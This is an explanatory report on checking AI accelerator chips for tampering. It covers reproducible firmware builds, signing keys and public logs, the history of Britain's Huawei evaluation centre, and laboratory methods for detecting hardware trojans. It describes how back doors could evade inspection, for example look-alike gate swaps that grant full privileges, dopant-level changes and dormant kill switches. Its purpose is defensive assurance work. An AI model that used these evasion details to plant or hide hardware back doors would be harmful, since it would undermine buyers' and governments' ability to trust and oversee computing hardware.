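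The method also needs a second compiler for the firmware's language, which may be hard to find. Nvidia has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for mathematical proof, and Ada has far fewer independent compilers than C. An alternative is to build the tools up from almost nothing. In 2023 developers of Guix, a free software distribution, showed how to build a modern compiler in stages, starting from a 357-byte program short enough to check by hand.

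Thompson's attack is a less pressing concern for most buyers than simpler ways to cheat, because a chip maker that controls the source, the compiler and the signing key doesn't need a self-reproducing compiler. The attack becomes more attractive once the source is public and many people check the builds. Simpler compiler attacks have already happened. In 2015, Chinese app developers downloaded altered copies of Apple's programming tools, which added malicious code to the apps they built.

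### What a match leaves open

The first instructions a chip runs are stored in read-only memory, which the factory fixes in the circuitry. This code determines which firmware the chip will accept, and a few extra lines could make it accept a second, undisclosed signing key. The maker can publish the source and the buyer can compile it, but there may be no shipped file to compare the result with. Some chips let software read out the memory, but the buyer then depends on the chip to return the real contents. Otherwise, a laboratory has to read the bits from the silicon.

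Attestation relies on evidence produced by the chip under suspicion. A rigged chip could run one firmware image and report the hash of another, or hash the correct image and then load extra code from hidden storage. On the H100, the host computer supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware at each start, so the buyer can hash the file before it enters the chip but cannot see what the chip then does with it.

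The same image can also behave differently on different chips, because permanent fuses or a separate settings file may switch functions on. The buyer needs to compare those too, and has to repeat the whole process after every update.

### The signing key

A buyer can use a matched image to learn which functions the firmware has now, but whoever holds the signing key can add functions later by signing a new image, which the chip will accept as genuine. For instance, the key holder could sign an update that makes the chip stop working on a certain date. Someone would still have to install the update, which is easy if the maker or a cloud operator can do it remotely and much harder if the owner controls every installation.

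Governments have tried to use this power. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to create and sign a version of the phone's software that would run only on that phone and would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Apple objected publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. If a chip maker received a similar order, a foreign buyer might not learn of it, especially if the order required secrecy.

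Thieves can also steal signing keys. In 2023 criminals published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that checks the first firmware a computer runs. The matching public values were stored in permanent fuses, so MSI could not simply replace the keys on machines it had already sold.

A public log can stop the key holder from using the key unnoticed. For every release, the maker adds the image's hash to a list that anyone can read and that is designed to expose any change to old entries. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value represents the whole list. To show that a release is in a log of about a million entries, the operator needs only 20 hashes, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Another short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing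 it. Buyers also need to compare the values they receive, in case the operator shows them different logs.

If a maker signs a special image for one customer and keeps it out of the log, an accurate attestation report will contain a hash that the customer cannot find in the log. If the maker logs the image, other people can ask what it is for. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. A device sends data to a server only if the server's attested software appears in the log. But a log entry is only a hash, so someone still has to rebuild the image from source to learn what the image contains.

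Co-signing can prevent misuse that logs would only reveal. Hummel prefers this rule, which requires two signatures on firmware, for data-centre devices. The chip stores a fingerprint of the owner's public key in permanent memory, and the owner can wait to sign an image until its own engineers have matched it with the source. The design of Caliptra, the open root of trust, allows for a second signature of this kind.

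However, co-signing also lets the owner refuse updates that other parties want, such as a repair to a licence check that the owner has learned to evade. The maker could gain leverage too, because under flexHEG's three-month update deadline it could stop the owner's chips by withholding an acceptable update. Co-signing also does not address functions in read-only memory or commands that the existing firmware accepts from the maker.

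### Nvidia's and AMD's firmware

Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, publish the source code for the driver that runs on the host computer, but not for most of the firmware inside the chip. Nvidia opened its Linux kernel driver in 2022, and its Blackwell chips require the open version. AMD's Linux driver was open long before.

| Software | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel driver | Open | Open |
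| Firmware for management and scheduling processors | Closed and signed | Closed and signed |
| Firmware for security processors | Closed and signed, some of it encrypted | Closed and signed, some of it encrypted |
| Start-up code in read-only memory | Closed | Closed |

Engineers can partly inspect some closed firmware. Both companies distribute many of the image files with their drivers, and an engineer can translate a file's machine instructions into a more readable form unless the file is encrypted. The result lacks the names and comments that programmers wrote in the source code, and Nvidia's main management firmware alone runs to tens of megabytes.

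AMD has shown some willingness to go further. In 2023 it published source code for the firmware that protects virtual machines on its server processors. In 2024 it promised users of its consumer graphics cards that it would publish documentation, and later source code, for the firmware that schedules the cards' work. That firmware runs on only one of each card's several internal processors.

A buyer of an H100 or an MI300X therefore cannot complete the first step of the check on the most important firmware. To make this possible without publishing anything, the makers could let the buyer's engineers rebuild the firmware in a secure room. Britain tried this with a Chinese supplier of telephone and broadband equipment.

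### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the source code and equipment that Huawei supplied to British phone and broadband companies.

Huawei owned the centre, which is unusual for a company under inspection. According to Verdict, Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, said the arrangement was meant to protect Huawei's intellectual property. Government security teams approved the building, as did Huawei's headquarters, which had to be satisfied that it could safely hold all the company's source code.

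The government exercised control by vetting the staff and approving their work. Every permanent employee needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the evaluation programme. An Oversight Board led by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported to the government every year.

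The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that in 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of how operators had combined Huawei products in their networks. It ended the year with 39 staff, so it completed roughly one product evaluation per person, on top of its other work.

Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year. For 2019, the auditors found that Huawei was late in meeting eight of 57 requests for hardware or software. In three cases, Huawei received findings before the NCSC or the operators did, though all three concerned low-impact problems. The centre could withhold information from Huawei, its owner. That year, it delayed giving Huawei full details of a vulnerability of national significance so that Britain could assess and limit the danger first.

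### Matching Huawei's builds

The centre first tried to match a Huawei product to its source code in 2011. It failed because Huawei's staff in China had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017.

Britain's "binary equivalence" standard was looser than a bit-for-bit match. It allowed the rebuilt program to differ from the shipped one as long as Huawei could easily explain the differences. Huawei struggled to meet even this standard. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

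Work on three more pilot products revealed the causes. Huawei's build machines contained leftover source code from earlier jobs. Some of its tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some compilers could produce different results from the same source. Components with identical version numbers contained significantly different code. The centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch than to keep pursuing matches one at a time.

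By the end of 2019 the centre had verified equivalence for eight product builds, but each match was still a special project rather than a routine result of Huawei's process. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also reports eight builds for 2020 but does not make clear whether they were the same eight. Huawei committed to equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board has published no annual report after the 2021 one, so outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei kept this promise.

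Huawei also supplied too many versions of its software. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of its 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each one. If a GPU maker sent every customer the same firmware, inspectors would avoid much of this work. Buyers in different countries could also share their results, which Britain could not do because it had no evidence that other countries used the same versions of Huawei's products.

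### Poor engineering and state interference

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The problems included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in parts of the software that anyone on the network could reach. The NCSC attributed the increase to the centre's growing skill and to some especially badly written components, not to a further decline in quality.

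Some of what the centre found would look suspicious to someone looking for back doors. Huawei's programmers had redefined functions with safe names to call unsafe ones, and the NCSC thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. In 2019, while repairing critical flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei added a command that turned off an additional layer of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed this to "a complete lack of security awareness".

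The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. That judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, and Huawei's equipment could still have contained a back door that the centre had missed. In 2018 the centre could not be confident that the source code it had read was the code used to build the programs running in British networks. It also concentrated on software. When US sanctions led Huawei to replace American components, the board warned that the centre would have to put more effort into analysing hardware.

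The absence of a reported back door is still some evidence that there was none. For a decade, people with security clearance and a strong reason to look had access to Huawei's equipment and, eventually, to its full source code. They would have had a considerable chance of finding a crude back door in the source. But the poor quality of the code makes this less reassuring, because a government that knew about the accidental flaws might not have needed to plant a back door. The NCSC warned that an attacker with enough access could use these flaws to read users' traffic or stop parts of a network from working.

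The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in successive reports that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Even that depended on HCSEC's work, which had given people in Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. Matching more builds to their source code would not have been enough to raise that assurance because, as the board pointed out in 2019, linking a program to its source gives no assurance about the quality or security of either.

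### How the arrangement ended

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a change in US sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The UK government made the removal compulsory in October 2022 through a legal order, *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, which explains that Huawei would have to use "unknown and untested tools". This would make it much harder, and potentially impossible, to give adequate assurance about the new equipment.

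The sanctions also delayed some of the inspectors' tools and equipment, because the centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and had therefore been under US trade restrictions since 2019. In November 2020 Huawei moved it to a separate company that was not under sanctions. A similar centre for AI chips would be just as vulnerable to trade restrictions. If Nvidia opened one in China, it would probably need US permission to send its source code there, and the US government could later withdraw that permission.

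The 2022 order requires 35 telecommunications companies to have updates evaluated, normally by the centre, before installing them on the Huawei equipment they were allowed to keep. Operators had objected that this could delay urgent repairs, so the government exempted emergency patches, provided that operators reduce the risks as far as they reasonably can and the government agrees to the patches' continued use. Any buyer that insists on checking every update will face the same choice between running unexamined code and leaving a known flaw unpatched.

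Public reporting stopped before the oversight committee's work ended. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the *Telegraph*, attributes the decision to shelve the annual report to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the responsible department confirmed in June 2024 that the committee's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The company that holds the centre still exists, and CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists a routine filing from December 2025, but the filing does not show how much evaluation the company still does.

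### Whether other suppliers could have passed

Huawei disputed the verdict on its engineering in its response to the 2022 consultation, which is summarised in the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). It argued that the government could not show that Huawei's products differed in quality from those of other suppliers, and that they received more scrutiny. The government replied that Huawei's combined risks were significantly greater than those of other suppliers, citing Chinese law, the sanctions and Huawei's large market share as well as the quality of its products.

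Huawei's point about the comparison was valid. No other supplier to British networks had a comparable centre with published results, so outsiders could not tell how many flaws the same 39 people would have found in equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. The HCSEC Oversight Board described matching source code to the program as normal in well-managed software engineering, but few commercial suppliers could have shown a match at the time. When the centre made its first attempt in 2011, reproducible builds were rare outside a few projects such as Bitcoin. The volunteers behind Debian, a widely used free operating system, began a systematic effort only in 2013.

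The objection is weaker against the other findings. Huawei was breaking its own secure programming rules and had shipped equipment that depended on an operating system nearing the end of its normal support. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards.

Under the 2022 order, an operator may treat a piece of Huawei equipment as safe enough if its quality and security are at least comparable to those of equivalent equipment from other suppliers. Operators can't apply that test properly without examining the other suppliers' equipment as closely as the centre examined Huawei's, and that comparison is missing. A buyer of AI chips could avoid the problem by asking every supplier for reproducible firmware, including Huawei, which now sells AI chips.

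## Inspecting finished chips in the laboratory

A buyer could match every reproducible firmware image and still miss a trigger built into the circuits among the arithmetic units. A laboratory can look for hidden circuits by photographing the chip and comparing the photographs with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry.

An inspector can see a trojan without triggering it, because its gates always take up space on the chip. Testing, by contrast, depends on guessing the trigger. However, the most detailed inspection methods destroy the chip. Comparing the chip with its layout also reveals only differences between the two, so it can expose a change made by the foundry or by someone who intercepted the layout file, but not a function that the designer included in the layout.

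### Comparing a chip with its layout

A finished chip is a stack of layers. The transistors lie at the bottom, on the silicon, and a modern processor has more than 15 layers of metal wiring above them. Small metal plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. Inspectors can recognise most types of standard cell by their distinctive arrangements of vias.

The quickest way to check the gates is from the back of the chip:

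1. A milling machine cuts away the package and much of the silicon from behind. A chemical etch then dissolves the remaining silicon to expose the bottom layer.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographs this layer by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. The microscope resolves much finer detail than visible light can, but each picture covers a tiny area, so even a small chip takes thousands of pictures.
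3. Software stitches the pictures together.
4. The software reads the position and type of every cell from the layout. It flips the layout to match the view from behind and stretches it slightly to correct for stitching errors.
5. The software cuts the picture into cells and checks each one. Where the layout has a filler cell, which contains no logic and only closes a gap, any vias suggest that someone has added a gate. Elsewhere, the software compares the cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.
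6. A person examines the cells that the software flags.

The resulting picture shows which gates the chip contains, but little of the wiring above them, so an attacker who only moved wires could escape detection. A fuller inspection involves stripping the chip one layer at a time. Inspectors trace the shapes in every layer, rebuild the layout from them and subtract the original layout from the result, as a 2021 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis explains. In the article's example, the differences were fill shapes that the foundry had added, so inspectors also need to know which changes a foundry makes routinely. They can then work out how the gates connect and check whether the circuit is logically equivalent to the original design, although this becomes harder as designs grow.

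### A blind test on four chips

Few researchers had published a complete test of this process, with the data, before Puschner, Moos and colleagues released *Red Team vs. Blue Team* in 2023. They used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing processes. A smaller number means smaller transistors.

The foundry had already made the chips, so the team could not add trojans to them. Moos instead altered the layouts so that they no longer matched the chips, as Ruhr University Bochum explains in *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023). This "red team" made ten changes to each chip's layout at random positions, four that looked like added gates and six that looked like replaced gates. The "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

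| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

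The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. All three misses were replaced gates on the 28 nm chip. Added gates were easier to find because they had vias where a filler cell should have had none.

The 517 false alarms came to about one per 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

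The perfect score of 30 out of 30 on the three older chips is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The red team also chose positions at random, whereas a real attacker would deliberately choose which gates to change. The result applies only to tampering after the design stage, since Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout contains no back doors.

### Gates that look alike

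The three misses could have occurred because the pictures were too poor or because different gates looked the same. A better microscope would help in the first case but might not in the second. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in March 2026, Kolja Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the 2023 pictures to find out which was the cause.

They first reduced each type of cell to a pattern of dots by lining up 50 examples and keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared different types of gate of the same width, since a wider or narrower gate would not fit in the same space. The similarity score is the share of the two cells' vias that line up. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 of those line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

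The same patterns can also improve detection. The software flags a cell if another type fits its picture clearly better than the type named in the layout. This method found all 24 replaced gates from the 2023 test, including the three that the blue team had missed at 28 nm. It also cut the false alarms for replaced gates from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. But on the 65 nm chip it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, because bright spots in the pictures looked like vias. The older method raised only six there, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

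The new method found all 24 replacements, but it cannot distinguish gates with identical via patterns, and the red team's random replacements happened not to involve any such pair. At 28 nm, five pairs of gates with different functions had identical via patterns. Four were pairs of an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, and a buffer, which repeats its input. The fifth was an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which give opposite outputs for the same inputs. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one identical pair, and the 65 nm library had none.

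The nine cell types in the five pairs account for about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip, or fewer than one in a hundred. This gap in coverage is small, but an attacker can target it. To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues simulated a back door in Ibex, a small processor with a public design. Replacing three gates in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made the processor give every program the highest level of access. They did not manufacture either version, but they could judge how the altered chips would look because the 2023 data already contained pictures of nearly all the cells involved.

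This back door was always on, so a test program that tried to read protected memory would expose it. Hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more replacements, which would give an inspector more to find. Functional tests and imaging are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it before manufacturing. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid all nine look-alike cell types in the 28 nm version of Ibex. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent, its power use by 0.022 per cent and its signal delays by 0.047 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A buyer with access to the layout could confirm that the designer followed the rule. Foundries could go further and ensure that no two cells in a library share a via pattern.

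Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as transistors shrink. The average similarity score was 0.50 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries. But that prediction is based on a single 28 nm library, and the 40 nm library had fewer very similar pairs than the 65 nm one, so size cannot be the only factor. The study also covers only attacks that swap one ready-made cell for another and leaves out changes to the manufacturing process, such as treating the silicon inside a gate differently.

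### Changes to the doping

Foundries add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. This process, called doping, determines how each transistor behaves. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues argued in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that an attacker could change a gate's behaviour through the doping alone, without changing any wire or via. One of their examples was a random-number generator based on an Intel design. The altered generator would pass its built-in self-test and produce numbers that looked random, but the attacker would have far fewer possibilities to try when guessing them.

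The following year, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues disputed that doping changes are "stealthy". They made a test chip containing gates that differed only in their doping and told them apart with an electron microscope. Doping affects how electric charge builds up under the beam, which changes how bright the contacts above the transistors appear.

Both papers are right, because they describe different inspections. An ordinary comparison of shapes does not reveal the changes, but an inspector who knows to look for them can find them, though at a high cost. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good pictures of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as pictures of a metal layer, because they need higher magnification. Dorschel and colleagues also expect that uniformly good doping-sensitive pictures of an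 entire chip would be expensive and difficult to get. An inspector could reasonably reserve the technique for a few critical parts, such as the random-number generator and the circuit that checks signatures.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through all the wiring layers, so they can show connections that a picture of the bottom layer misses. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest wires, so researchers use ptychography, in which they move the chip through the beam in small overlapping steps and record the interference pattern at each one. A computer works out which structure would have produced all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The method needs an intense beam whose waves are in step, which usually comes from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building.

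Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe how their team cut a cylinder 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide out of an Intel processor that cost about $50. They reconstructed the cylinder's wiring at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron near Zurich. They then built an instrument that tilts and rotates a flat chip in the beam, so that no sample has to be cut out. They also inserted a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and it was obvious when they compared the file with the image. This test was much easier than the blind one in 2023 because there was only one change and the team knew about it.

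The best resolution so far is 4 nm, which *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports for a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process. The researchers found that a slight wobble in the beam had been blurring earlier images. They replaced each long exposure with many short ones, grouped these by beam position, and summed each group.

Finer detail takes much longer, so the record images cover tiny areas.

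| Instrument | What it scanned | Resolution | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2019 | 0.3 mm square of a 16 nm chip | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019 | Area 0.04 mm wide on the same type of chip | 19 nm | 60 hours |
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | Piece of a 7 nm chip, under 0.005 mm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours |
| Tabletop machine, 2026 | About 0.025 × 0.01 mm of a 130 nm chip | 75–80 nm | Just over 10 hours |

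Processing the data can take longer than the scan. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography*, a 2023 study at Argonne National Laboratory, researchers scanned 25 by 93 micrometres of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours. Eight graphics processors then took another 362 hours to turn the measurements into two-dimensional views, before the three-dimensional reconstruction began. The researchers aimed to reduce both times with machine learning.

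Scans should become faster, as the Swiss Light Source has since had a major upgrade. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that the 40-hour scan could in theory shrink to an hour. Arrell (2025), in *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, forecasts a similar speedup, of up to a hundredfold, for brain tissue. Holler (2026), a member of the team behind the record, describes new optics and a fast shutter for the stronger beam. However, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and proposed saving time by exploiting the flat, layered structure that all chips share.

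Most of these samples would never work again, although researchers often call X-ray imaging non-destructive. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes cutting the 4 nm sample out of the chip with an ion beam. X-rays at the Swiss Light Source penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so much of a thick chip's silicon has to be removed first. *BeST* (2026) also thinned a commercial 40 nm microcontroller from the back before imaging part of it at a synchrotron in Hamburg. A chip might survive careful thinning, but no buyer would put it back into a data centre without a good reason.

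A tabletop machine would spare inspectors the wait for a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from an electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The electron beam strikes a thin platinum layer on the back of the chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays that pass through the circuits to a detector. A new detector cut the scan time for the same region from about 240 hours to just over 10, and the researchers calculate that under two hours would have given comparable images. The machine resolves wires 160 nm wide, which is fine enough for a chip from the early 2000s but much too coarse for the lower layers of an AI accelerator.

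### Infrared imaging

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength longer than about 1.1 micrometres, so an infrared camera can image a chip's circuits through the back of the chip. AI accelerators normally sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon under the cooler. An inspector could therefore photograph every chip in a delivery without damaging any of them. In 2023 Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer, described a low-cost version of this method for checking chips already mounted on circuit boards.

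Because of the light's wavelength, an ordinary infrared microscope blurs together features less than roughly a micrometre apart, though special lenses resolve details several times finer. On the 28 nm chip in the 2023 test, the average cell was only about 0.8 micrometres across. Inspectors can use infrared pictures to see that a block of circuitry is missing, enlarged or in the wrong place, but they usually cannot identify individual gates. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build tiny optical markers into standard cells so that inspectors could tell them apart under infrared light.

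Infrared imaging works best alongside destructive inspection. A laboratory could take a few chips apart, then use infrared images to check that the rest have the same overall structure. This would be a good defence against a shipper who substituted a different chip, but it would be unlikely to catch a foundry that altered a handful of gates.

### Power and electromagnetic screening

A laboratory can also measure a chip while it runs. Transistors draw current and give off weak electromagnetic signals when they switch, so an extra circuit may change both. The measurements take minutes and leave the chip intact, so an inspector could screen an entire delivery and take apart only the suspicious chips.

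Thummala, Winton and colleagues tested this on a small microcontroller running an encryption program (*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, 2026). They recorded its power use 2,000 times with clean firmware and trained a neural network on 1,600 of the recordings to recognise normal behaviour. They used the other 400 to set the alarm threshold. They then tested the network on recordings made with altered firmware, which were not in its training data.

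The method flagged 93.2 per cent of recordings from firmware containing four changes at once when it was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean recordings. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it flagged 97.1 per cent. Results varied widely when each change was tested separately.

| Change to the firmware | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Extra calculation after a particular input | 100% |
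| Added delay | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the encrypted output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that the test never used | 0% |

The last row matters most to a buyer worried about a kill switch. The hidden command did nothing during the test, so it left no trace in the power measurements for the network to find. A dormant hardware trojan draws a little power, but perhaps too little to notice.

Thummala and colleagues describe the 93.2 per cent figure as the share of tampered devices detected, but all the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session. They acknowledge that the method needs testing on more devices. Chips of the same model vary, which would make small changes harder to detect. The researchers also altered only the firmware, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects changed circuits.

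The result for the hidden command is also odd. Thummala and colleagues call it no better than chance, but their figures show that the network scored every recording from that firmware as more normal than the clean ones. If the result were due to chance, the two sets of scores would be mixed together. Something other than the tampering, such as gradual drift in the equipment, may have influenced the scores.

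False alarms also matter in a large delivery. If 10 of 10,000 chips had been altered and the method achieved its best overall result, it would flag about nine altered chips and 100 clean ones. A laboratory would then have about 109 chips to take apart, which is far fewer than 10,000 but still a great deal of work.

The method of Thummala and colleagues requires recordings from devices known to be clean. If the foundry altered the whole series, any chip the buyer chose as a reference would contain the same trojan. In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues at IBM suggested measuring a few chips first and then taking them apart. If these chips match the layout under the microscope, their earlier measurements can serve as the reference for the rest, so the screening is only as reliable as that inspection.

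*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that aims to detect trojans without a clean reference. Software converts each electromagnetic recording of a chip into a picture of its frequencies over time, then sorts the pictures into groups. A clean chip should produce one group, while a chip whose trojan switches on partway through the recordings should produce two.

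Tahghigh and Salmani tested an encryption circuit on an FPGA (a configurable chip) with four different trojans. Two leaked the encryption key and two turned encryption off. The software flagged all four and correctly put the clean circuit's recordings in a single group. But Tahghigh and Salmani had triggered every trojan during its test. Under their rules, a chip counts as suspicious only if at least a fifth of its recordings appear abnormal. For one trojan, the software classed 21 per cent of the recordings as abnormal, even though the trojan had been active in only about 11 per cent. If the software had sorted those recordings perfectly, it would have judged the chip clean. A kill switch waiting for a secret number would produce no abnormal recordings.

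None of these studies measured the smallest circuit that their method could detect. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) gives some idea of the difficulty. It simulated trojans that an attacker could introduce through a corrupted library of standard cells. It used small designs, with fewer than 100,000 gates, so that any change in power would stand out, but the change still fell within the normal variation between chips. An attacker who controls the library can also adjust the published power figures to match the altered cells, which leaves the designer with a false reference.

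An AI accelerator would be much harder to screen. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If its 80 billion transistors shared that power evenly, a hidden block of 40,000 transistors, the size of one of Petrie's security blocks, would draw about a third of a milliwatt, and a simple trigger of a few hundred transistors would draw a few microwatts. A probe held close to one part of the chip would pick up less background from the rest of the chip, but the inspector would have to repeat the measurement at many positions.

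### Scaling up to an AI accelerator

None of the imaging studies examined an AI accelerator, so the estimates that follow are extrapolations. They are for Nvidia's Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 square millimetres each. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it with its 4NP process, which is several generations beyond 28 nm. Nvidia's newer Rubin has 336 billion transistors, so it would probably take longer to inspect.

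Scanning one square millimetre of one layer of a 14 nm chip with an electron microscope would take about 29 days and produce 1.25 terabytes of data, according to a calculation in Electronic Device Failure Analysis. The chip's smallest features need about one pixel per nanometre, which comes to a trillion pixels. The calculation assumes two microseconds per pixel and some overlap between pictures. Blackwell's features are smaller, so the same resolution might not be enough.

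| Method, with one instrument | Basis | Extrapolated to both Blackwell dies |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, at the speed of the 28 nm test | 36 hours for 0.96 mm² | 7 years |
| Electron microscope, 1 nm per pixel | 29 days per mm² | 127 years and 2,000 terabytes |
| X-rays at 4 nm, bottom micrometre only | 14,000 points per second | 57,000 years |
| X-rays at 4 nm, 100 times faster | Forecast after the upgrade | 570 years |
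| X-rays at 250 nm | Under 30 hours per cm², forecast by Levi and Aeppli | Under 3 weeks |

The first row is too optimistic, because images just sharp enough to distinguish 28 nm cells would blur Blackwell's cells together. The last row is plausible if synchrotrons improve as Levi and Aeppli expect, but 250 nm is only enough to check the upper wiring and the general arrangement of blocks.

Zeiss, a German microscope maker, sells an electron microscope that scans with 91 beams at once, which could in principle cut the 127 years to about 17 months. Several of these microscopes working together could finish in a few months. A government could afford to scan one chip this way, but not the thousands needed to find a rare alteration. One chip might be enough if the foundry had altered the entire series.

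People would also have to examine the false alarms. Blackwell might contain ten billion standard cells, a rough guess from its transistor count. If the method of Dorschel and colleagues performed as well as it did at 28 nm, it would flag about 620,000 unaltered cells. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about five working years. Nobody has published how many look-alike gates the 4NP library contains, and that number could matter more than the imaging time, because extra microscopes would not help with look-alike gates. Blackwell's multiprocessors are meant to be copies of the same design, so software could compare them and pick out any that differ.

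The packaging adds silicon to inspect. Blackwell's two dies share a package with eight stacks of memory, each with at least eight memory dies on top of a die that contains control logic. That makes more than 70 dies, not counting the silicon that connects them. The logic under each stack handles data on its way to and from memory, so it would be a useful place for an exfiltration path. An inspector would have to separate the stacks and prepare each die individually. Some newer manufacturing processes, including Intel's 18A, also run power wiring across the back of the chip. If AI accelerators adopt this design, the wiring will block infrared imaging of the gates from behind, and laboratories will have to remove it first.

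Inspecting only the governance mechanism would be much more practical. At Blackwell's average density, one of Petrie's security blocks covers about 0.0003 square millimetres, and a microscope could photograph one layer of it at 1 nm per pixel in about 13 minutes. Photographing one layer of all 10,000 blocks would take about three months. A separate guarantee processor with a billion transistors would cover nearly 8 square millimetres and take a little over seven months, or about three weeks with ten microscopes. These estimates exclude the time needed to prepare the chip and photograph the wiring layers. The rest of the accelerator, including the arithmetic units, would remain unexamined.

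## Hidden functions found in products on sale

In most laboratory studies of hardware trojans, researchers planted or simulated the trojans themselves, so they knew there was something to find. Since 2012, however, outsiders have published several cases of undocumented functions in chips that customers were already using. None of the cases below involves an AI accelerator, but they show what people can find without the maker's help, and how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a function is a back door or a forgotten test feature.

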